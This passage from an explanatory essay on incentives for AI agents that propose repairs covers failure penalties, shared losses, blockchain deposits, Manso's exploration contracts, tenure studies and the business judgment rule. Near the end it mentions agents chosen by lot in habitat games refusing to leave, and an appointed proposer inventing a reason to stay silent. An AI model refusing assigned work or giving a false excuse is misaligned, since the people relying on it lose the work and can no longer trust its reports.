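is larger than η. Here Q(s, a) is the long-run value of taking action a, including any fees the agent will pay later. The gap is the difference between the best action and what the default policy would do on average. If intervening gains 6 points when a server is down, 2 when it is slow and nothing when it is healthy, a fee of 1 makes the agent intervene in the first two cases and a fee of 3 only in the first. A fee of 7 stops it from ever intervening.

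Jacq and colleagues show how to calculate the highest useful fee, above which the agent never acts. It equals the largest gap found in any situation when the agent otherwise follows the default policy. Below a lower limit, the agent never leaves anything to the default policy. A fee between the two limits can prevent many interventions without much loss. On Atari video games, agents whose default policy was to press buttons at random took control in only some situations, but scored close to a standard learning method and sometimes beat it.

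A flat fee is worse than a failure penalty at separating good proposals from bad ones. Suppose the company replaces its failure penalty of 9 with a fee of 3.6 for every proposal. An agent whose repair has a 60% chance of working pays the same on average as before. An agent with a 95% chance pays 3.6 instead of an average of 0.45, and one with a 10% chance pays 3.6 instead of an average of 8.1. The fee makes more sense as a charge for reviewers' time, which the company spends on good and bad proposals alike.

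### What counts as a failure

A company also has to decide whether a rejected proposal counts as a failure. If it does, p in the formula becomes the chance that colleagues accept a repair and it then works, rather than just the chance that it works.

That chance can be very low even for good proposals. In *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026), six language-model agents reviewed six designs for a system that lets computers agree on a result even if some are faulty or dishonest. All six met the fixed requirements for safety and efficiency, but when every reviewer had a veto, the group rejected them all. Reviewers that prioritised proofs objected to the efficient designs, those that prioritised efficiency objected to the designs with thorough proofs, and those that prioritised simplicity objected to new mechanisms.

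Under a rule that averaged the reviewers' scores instead, all six designs passed. The agents then negotiated a rule that accepted two designs, and three after one revision. Each rule ran only once, so the exact numbers mean little. But if rejection had carried a penalty under the unanimous rule, every proposer would have lost points and done better by staying silent.

Requiring unanimous approval blocks many good proposals even when reviewers mostly agree. If six reviewers each approve 90% of good proposals, independently of one another, only 53% get through. An agent that is certain its own repair would work, but also certain that someone else's will, would then stay silent even with a bounty of 6, because it needs a 60% chance of success to make proposing worthwhile.

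The simplest remedy is to penalise a proposal only if the group tries it and it fails. If a proposal has a 10% chance of acceptance and rejection carries no penalty, the expected bounty and the expected penalty are both a tenth of what they would be if acceptance were certain. The agent therefore proposes at the same level of confidence as before, as long as preparing the proposal takes little effort. The company could also penalise a rejected proposal only when reviewers find a specific fault. Under the rule the agents negotiated, an objection counted only if it identified a concrete technical problem that others could check.

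Mistakes in checking results have the same effect as unfair rejections. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that an automatic test may mark a valid answer wrong because it isn't on the list of accepted answers. In Moon's study, a simple automatic grader agreed with carefully checked labels on 84% of a random sample of replies, compared with 97% for the main language-model grader. If a company's test wrongly fails one working repair in ten, a perfect repair has a 90% chance of counting as a success.

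### Deposits and penalties on blockchains

Public blockchains have had to define failure in precise terms because strangers run them and real money is at risk. On Ethereum, operators called validators lock up currency as a stake and take turns proposing blocks of transactions and voting on them. A validator that misses a scheduled vote pays a small penalty, comparable to what it would have earned, while one that misses its turn to propose a block only misses out on the reward. Validators that sign contradictory messages, such as two different blocks for the same turn, face a much harsher penalty called *slashing*. A slashed validator loses part of its stake and has to leave, and it loses more if many others commit the same offence around the same time.

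Like UMA, Ethereum can charge for missed votes because the expected voters are known in advance. A validator that proposes an honest block earns nothing if the other validators don't adopt it, but it keeps its stake.

Proposals to change a blockchain's rules are closer to the repair case, because nobody has a duty to make one. On the Cosmos Hub, supporters of a proposal put down a deposit before it goes to a vote. They get it back if voters reject the proposal in the ordinary way, but lose it if more than a third of the votes are "no with veto", an option meant for spam and harmful proposals. Polkadot also returns the deposit required to bring a proposal to a decision, even if the proposal is defeated, unless a separate vote cancels it as malicious or improper.

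Suppose a proposer puts down a deposit of 9 points and loses it only if the proposal is vetoed. If the proposal has a 30% chance of passing and a 1% chance of a veto, the proposer's expected loss is 0.09 points. If every defeat forfeited the deposit, the expected loss would be 6.3 points. The lenient rule therefore keeps unpopular but serious proposals worthwhile. However, voters have to read more weak proposals, and people who can't spare the points for a deposit still need a sponsor to propose anything.

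### Where the money for bounties comes from

If the agents belong to different companies, as in Zhao's market, somebody has to pay for their incentives. Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) showed that a team can't fund these incentives by dividing its own output when nobody can see who contributed what.

Suppose any of five agents can add 20 points to the team's output with an hour of work, but gives up 12 points to do it. The work is worth doing, but if the agents share the output equally, the one that does it gets back only 4 points. To make every worthwhile hour attractive, each agent would have to receive the full 20 points that its work adds. Since nobody can tell which agent did the work, the team would have to give all five agents 20 points each, a total of 100 points for 20 points of output.

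A team produces output y, and agent i receives a share wᵢ(y). If the team distributes exactly what it produces, the shares add up to y, so one more point of output raises them by one point in total. For agent i to work the efficient amount, its own share has to rise by one point for each extra point of output. With n agents, the shares would have to rise by n points in total, which is impossible when n is two or more.

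An outsider can solve the problem by covering the difference. Suppose a job is worth 50 points and succeeds if all five agents do their part. Each agent pays the outsider 40 points in advance. If the job succeeds, the outsider takes the 50 points of output and pays each agent 50, leaving each agent 10 points ahead and the outsider even. If the job fails, each agent loses its 40 points. The difference between success and failure is therefore the full 50 points for every agent. But the outsider makes 200 points if the job fails, which gives it a reason to sabotage the job. Many agents would also be unable or unwilling to risk 40 points on their colleagues' work.

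Bounties for repairs can avoid this problem because the company can see from the log whose repair worked. With three proposers and a bounty of 5, the company pays out 9 points on average, while the agents together expect to gain about 47 points from a working server. If the company keeps the penalties as fines, it collects 10.8 points, more than enough to pay for the bounties. The problem returns when one agent finds the fault, another writes the repair and a third tests it, but the log records only that the server recovered.

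Holmström's limit doesn't apply in the same way to reinforcement learning, because training rewards aren't money and don't have to be split among the agents. If a success is worth 50 points in total, a designer can give each of the five agents the full 50. This kind of team reward gives each agent the right incentive to help the team, although the credit-assignment problem remains.

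## Protecting, sharing and assigning the proposer's risk

Bounties for proposing and charges for staying silent change what a proposal earns. A company can also change who bears the loss when a proposal fails. It can protect the proposer, divide the loss among everyone who stood to benefit, or decide in advance whose turn it is to take the risk.

### Forgiving early failure

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, analysed how an employer should pay a worker to try new methods when the employer can see the results but not the worker's actions. In each of the model's two periods, the worker can use a familiar method with a known chance of success, try a new method, or do no work. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but a single success makes it look better than the familiar one. In Manso's terms, *exploitation* means using the familiar method in both periods, and *exploration*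 means starting with the new method and returning to the familiar one if it fails. Wages can't be negative, so the harshest punishment is to pay nothing.

Suppose an engineer faces two server failures, and each successful repair is worth 50 points to the company. The familiar repair works 50% of the time. The new one works 40% of the time at first, but after one success its chance rises to 90%. Exploitation produces one success on average. Exploration produces

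0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.06 successes,

so it is worth 53 points to the company instead of 50.

The familiar repair takes effort worth 3 points to the engineer and the new one takes 4. If the engineer does nothing, the server recovers by itself 20% of the time. With ordinary performance pay of 10 points per success, the engineer expects 10 − 6 = 4 points from exploitation and 10.6 − 7.4 = 3.2 from exploration, and therefore sticks to the familiar repair. The company could change this by paying more than 23 points per success, but that would cost it almost 25 points on average. Manso's formulas give a much cheaper contract:

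| First repair | Second repair | Total pay |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | 20.8 |
| Fails | Works | 10 |
| Works | Fails | 0 |
| Fails | Fails | 0 |

This costs the company 10.5 points on average, and the engineer now expects 3.1 points from exploration and 1.7 from exploitation. An early success earns nothing by itself because the familiar method is more likely to produce early success. An engineer who fails and then recovers earns more than one whose early success doesn't last.

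Sometimes the cheapest contract even pays for an early failure. This happens when the new method takes much more effort than the old one and will probably fail the first time, so that a failure is better evidence that the agent tried it than two successes would be. But such a payment also rewards doing nothing, so the contract has to include a larger reward for two successes.

The engineer also has to believe that the company will keep its promise. Manso shows that a series of one-period contracts always costs more than the best long-term contract for exploration, and in some cases can't produce exploration at all. The effect of job security is less clear-cut, because the threat of dismissal after a failure discourages both new methods and idleness. Removing the threat helps only if fear is a bigger problem than idleness.

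### A lemonade stand with five pay schemes

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) tested these ideas with a computer game at Harvard. Participants ran a lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location, price and recipe. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a strategy for the business district and mentioned never having tried anywhere else. The best location was the school, but it needed a very different recipe and price, so anyone who moved there was likely to lose money at first.

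The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups. One group received a fixed wage, another received half of all its profits, and a third received half of its profits from the last ten rounds only. The other two groups were paid like the third, but a participant's game ended after ten rounds if they had earned too little by then. In one of these two groups, participants whose game ended early received compensation.

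| Pay scheme | Rounds spent away from the business district, first half | Participants at the school in the final round |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Share of all profits | 51% | 40% |
| Share of late profits | 82% | 80% |
| Share of late profits, with early termination | 47% | 45% |
| The same, with compensation | 59% | 65% |

Participants paid only for late profits also had the highest average profits over the whole game, 111 units per round, compared with 102 for those on a fixed wage and 96 for those paid a share of all profits. They had no immediate financial reason to work during the first half, yet they spent as long on their decisions as those paid a share of all profits. Those on a fixed wage spent about a fifth less time and kept poorer records. Protection from failure therefore worked better when people could also earn a reward for later success.

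The evidence on compensation is weaker. The final-round figures leave out people whose game ended early, who made up 18% of the termination group and 27% of the group with compensation. When Ederer and Manso compared everyone's location after ten rounds instead, the difference between these two groups was not statistically significant.

The game was also designed to reward exploration. If the business district had been the best location, the most adventurous group would have wasted the most rounds. Each person ran their stand alone, so nobody could wait for a colleague to try the school first.

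*Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”* (Huang, Jiang and Li, 2025) is a registered repeat of the experiment with at least 379 people in Shanghai and 144 in Massachusetts. The registry still listed it as ongoing in March 2026.

### Long grants and secure jobs

Scientists face a similar choice between safe and risky projects over much longer periods. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding biomedical research in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) supports selected scientists for years at a time, is lenient at the first review, and phases out funding if it doesn't renew an appointment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly funds specific projects and is less forgiving at renewal.

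Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 HHMI scientists with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prizes early in their careers. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they estimated that HHMI support led to 39% more publications and 96% more papers among the most-cited 1%. It also led to 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than anything the scientist had published before the appointment. The increase in both hits and flops suggests that the scientists were taking bigger risks.

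However, HHMI picked its scientists because they looked exceptional. They already had 2.3 times as many top-1% papers as the comparison group before their appointments, according to a critique on the blog Nintil. By the end of their careers the ratio was 2.7, a much smaller change than the headline estimate suggests, although career totals include the earlier papers and so understate the difference after appointment. The study's statistical adjustment can account only for differences the researchers could measure. Nintil also disputes the study's claim that a typical NIH grant lasts three years, since fewer than 10% of the main type were that short. Even a perfect comparison would not show whether tolerance of failure mattered more than HHMI's money or the freedom to change direction.

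Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, avoided the selection problem by offering professors hypothetical grants of random size and length and asking how each would change their research. Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure, a job that a university can't easily take away. Realistic changes in a grant's design, of 15% to 30%, altered the chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. Professors may not know how they would behave with a real grant, but the result suggests that a few more years of funding offer little protection to someone who could still lose their job.

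Tenure seems to have mixed effects. In *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) followed 12,611 American academics from five years before they received tenure to five years after. About two-thirds took up at least one new topic afterwards, and their work became more novel, but they produced fewer papers among the most-cited 5% in their fields. Publication rates stayed high in laboratory sciences but fell in subjects such as mathematics and sociology.

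If tenure only made academics take bigger risks, they would probably produce more hits as well as more flops, as the HHMI scientists did. Hits may have dropped because some academics worked less hard once their jobs were safe, because they had made an exceptional effort just before the tenure decision, or because readers take longer to appreciate unusual work. Ageing is an unlikely explanation, since the changes followed the year of tenure whether it came six or 14 years after the doctorate. However, Tripodi and colleagues had no randomly chosen group of academics who were denied tenure for comparison.

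### Dividing the loss

Protecting individuals doesn't deal with colleagues who wait for one another, because an agent that risks nothing may still leave the work to somebody else. Dividing the penalty addresses the waiting more directly. In the model with five agents, a success gave the proposer only a fifth of the group's benefit, while a failure left it with the whole penalty. If all n agents split the penalty equally, the proposer pays L/n. When everyone else fails with probability x, proposing is worthwhile for the agent if

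pBx > (1 − p)L/n.

Multiplying both sides by n gives npBx > (1 − p)L, which is the condition for the proposal to benefit the group as a whole. The agent therefore wants to propose exactly when doing so would benefit the group.

With p = 0.6, B = 10 and L = 9 as before, each of the five agents proposed 20% of the time under individual penalties, and the group had no working repair about 53% of the time. With a shared penalty, the agents are indifferent when x = 0.72/6 = 0.12. Each then proposes 69% of the time, and the chance that the group has no working repair drops to about 7%. The group's expected total rises from 20 to 34 points, close to the 36 it would get from exactly three proposals.

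Agents still have a reason to withhold bad proposals. An agent that expects no other proposals needs to be 15% confident in its repair, down from 47%, so it still withholds one with a 10% chance of working. But if a failure does more harm than L, the company has to raise L before dividing it.

The company also has to divide the penalty among the agents rather than apply it in full to each one, as a team reward would. If all five agents gain 10 points from a success but each loses the full 9 from a failure, the proposer risks as much as it did under an individual penalty, and proposing is again worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below about 53%.

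Sharing the penalty doesn't compensate the proposer for the work of preparing a proposal. Suppose each proposal takes effort worth 1 point, which only the proposer bears. If all agents propose equally often, the best achievable failure rate for the group is then about 10%. Agents deciding for themselves would let it reach 21%, because each would rather a colleague did the preparation. The company could compensate proposers for their effort, but it would then have to check that they had made any.

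Sharing the penalty also makes it harder for an agent to learn whether its own proposals are good. A lone proposer whose repairs work 10% of the time loses 7.1 points on average with an individual penalty, but only 0.6 with a shared one. If several agents propose at once, their scores all move together, which brings back the credit-assignment problem from training. The eight hunters also shared every penalty, and they still learned to stop hunting. A company can reduce the credit-assignment problem by dividing the penalty while recording whose repairs worked.

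In theory, colleagues who share a penalty will also scrutinise one another's proposals more carefully. Evidence from lending suggests this effect may be small. Giné and Karlan (2014), in *Group versus Individual Liability*, studied a bank in the Philippines that had required borrowers to cover one another's missed repayments. When the bank dropped this rule for randomly chosen groups, repayment did not get worse. The borrowers had already joined groups under the old rule and kept meeting in them, so strangers might behave differently.

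### Choosing who goes first

Appointing a proposer removes the need to wait and see who will act. In the student experiments with theft, a small difference in cost was enough to single out a volunteer.

In Diekmann and Przepiorka's *Take One for the Team!* (2016), groups played the volunteer's dilemma repeatedly. Groups of equals tended to settle into taking turns, whereas groups with one member who lost less by volunteering tended to leave the job to that person. Nobody had to impose either arrangement, although repetition gave people time to work one out.

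For a single urgent repair, the company should normally appoint its most capable agent. Suppose one agent's repairs work 80% of the time and its four colleagues' repairs work 60%. Rotating the job among all five lowers the average to 64%, and the group loses 8 points per incident. AGORA's mixed team also did better on web research questions with its strongest agent in charge.

Rotation makes more sense if practice improves the other agents. Suppose taking turns for 20 incidents would bring all of them up to 80%, but lose the group up to 160 points. If the best agent is unavailable for one incident in ten, having a better substitute gains the group an average of 1 point per incident. The company would then need about 160 more incidents to make up the loss. It would need fewer if it required several good proposals at a time, or if always appointing the same agent meant that one agent took every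 penalty.

A lottery is useful when nobody knows who would make the best proposer, or when the agents would argue about it. Ethereum uses one to choose which validator proposes each block. If that validator is offline, nobody has to choose a replacement, because another validator's turn comes 12 seconds later. A company could similarly give each engineer a deadline for starting a repair, after which responsibility passes to the next person.

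Drawing lots works only if the agents accept the result. In the two habitat games where Zarov and colleagues' agents ran out of air, most of those chosen by lot had refused to leave. An appointed proposer may likewise invent a reason to stay silent if the penalty is high enough.

Appointed agents are less likely to refuse if the group shares the penalty. When L = 9, the group does best with three proposers. The third adds 0.16 × 6 = 0.96 points to its own expected benefit, but faces an expected penalty of 3.6 if it bears the penalty alone. If five agents share the penalty, its expected share falls to 0.72, so it is willing to propose. A fourth proposer would gain only 0.38 points, less than its share of the penalty. If the company appoints three agents, those three will therefore want to propose and the other two will prefer to stay silent.

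### Protecting directors who did their homework

Company law has a long-established form of conditional protection, the *business judgment rule*. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, courts presume that directors were informed when they made a decision, acted in good faith and honestly believed it served the company. Shareholders who sue over a bad result have to overcome that presumption, for example by showing that a director had a conflict of interest or was grossly negligent. If they can't, the court won't consider whether the decision was wise.

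The rule addresses a problem much like the proposer's. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of earning a company $50 million and a 40% chance of losing $20 million. A director who owns 0.1% of the company expects to gain $22,000 from the project. If the director also had to pay 1% of any loss, the expected payment would be $80,000, so the director would have a reason to reject a project worth $22 million on average to the company.

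The protection depends on how the directors reached their decision. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union grossly negligent for approving the sale of the company after a two-hour meeting. The price was well above what the shares had been trading at, but the directors had not properly examined whether it was a good offer. The following year, Delaware allowed companies to exempt directors from damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith.

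In *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984), the same court explained that the rule can also protect a conscious decision not to act, but does not apply when directors fail to act without having made a decision. A company could likewise accept "I checked the logs and found nothing worth trying" from an engineer, but ask for an explanation from one who never looked.

Several studies suggest that weaker liability encourages risk-taking. Manso cites research linking innovation to bankruptcy laws that favour debtors and to labour laws that make dismissal harder. *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Innovation* (Lin, Liu and Manso, 2021) examines American states that made it harder for shareholders to sue directors on a company's behalf. Because the states changed their laws in different years, the study could compare companies covered by a new law with those not yet covered. Covered companies spent more on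 research and produced more patents in fields that were new to them. They also had more patents with very many citations and more with very few.

Banking is a less encouraging example. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studied New England bankers who were personally liable for some of their banks' losses. New marriage laws in the nineteenth century protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, so bankers who married after the change had less to lose. Their banks borrowed more, made more risky and fraudulent loans, delayed admitting losses, and lost more in the depression of the 1870s.

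Neither study tests the business judgment rule itself. The main difference between them may be who bears the loss from a failure. When a research project fails, the loss falls mostly on shareholders, who would also have benefited from its success. A bank's depositors can lose their savings but don't share in the profits from a risky loan.

### Penalising carelessness instead of failure

The main objection to protecting proposers, which the bankers illustrate, is that people who don't bear the consequences of their failures will take too many risks or stop checking their work. The usual reply is to keep penalties for negligence, concealment and repeated errors.

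Suppose that reading the server logs takes effort worth 1 point and raises a repair's chance of working from 20% to 60%. A colleague already has an 80% chance of fixing the server. A fully protected agent expects to gain 0.2 × 6 − 1 = 0.2 points from a careful proposal and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 from a careless one, so it doesn't read the logs. A penalty of 9 for every failure would make both proposals worse than proposing nothing.

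The company could instead investigate half of all failed repairs and deduct 2 points if the agent hadn't read the logs. A careless proposal then has an expected value of −0.4 points, while a careful one is still worth 0.2, so the agent reads the logs and proposes.

Protecting careful agents from penalties depends on investigators recognising careful work. If investigators wrongly blame careful agents for one in ten of their failures, a careful proposal is still worth 0.12 points with a penalty of 2, but −0.16 with a penalty of 9. At the higher penalty, the agent stays silent even though the rule is supposed to protect it.

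Such mistakes are likely if the investigators know how the repair turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, found that people rated the same decision worse when it led to a bad result, even though the decision-maker could not have known what would happen. Investigators could avoid some of this bias by assessing a random sample of proposals without being told which failed.

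Repeated failure is easier to measure than carelessness, but a short record can be misleading. If the company suspends any agent that fails at least four times in five attempts, it will suspend 74% of agents whose repairs work only 20% of the time, but also 9% of those whose repairs work 60% of the time. Waiting for at least eight failures in ten attempts reduces suspensions in the 60% group to about 1% and still catches 68% of the 20% group. However, agents in the 20% group will make more bad repairs before the company suspends them.

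Concealment deserves a separate penalty because the rest of the group can't learn from a hidden failure. American aviation combines all of these conditions. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a safety rule can avoid a fine or suspension by reporting it, normally within ten days, to a confidential system run by NASA. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or pilots whom the regulator has found in violation during the previous five years. The regulator can still record the violation.
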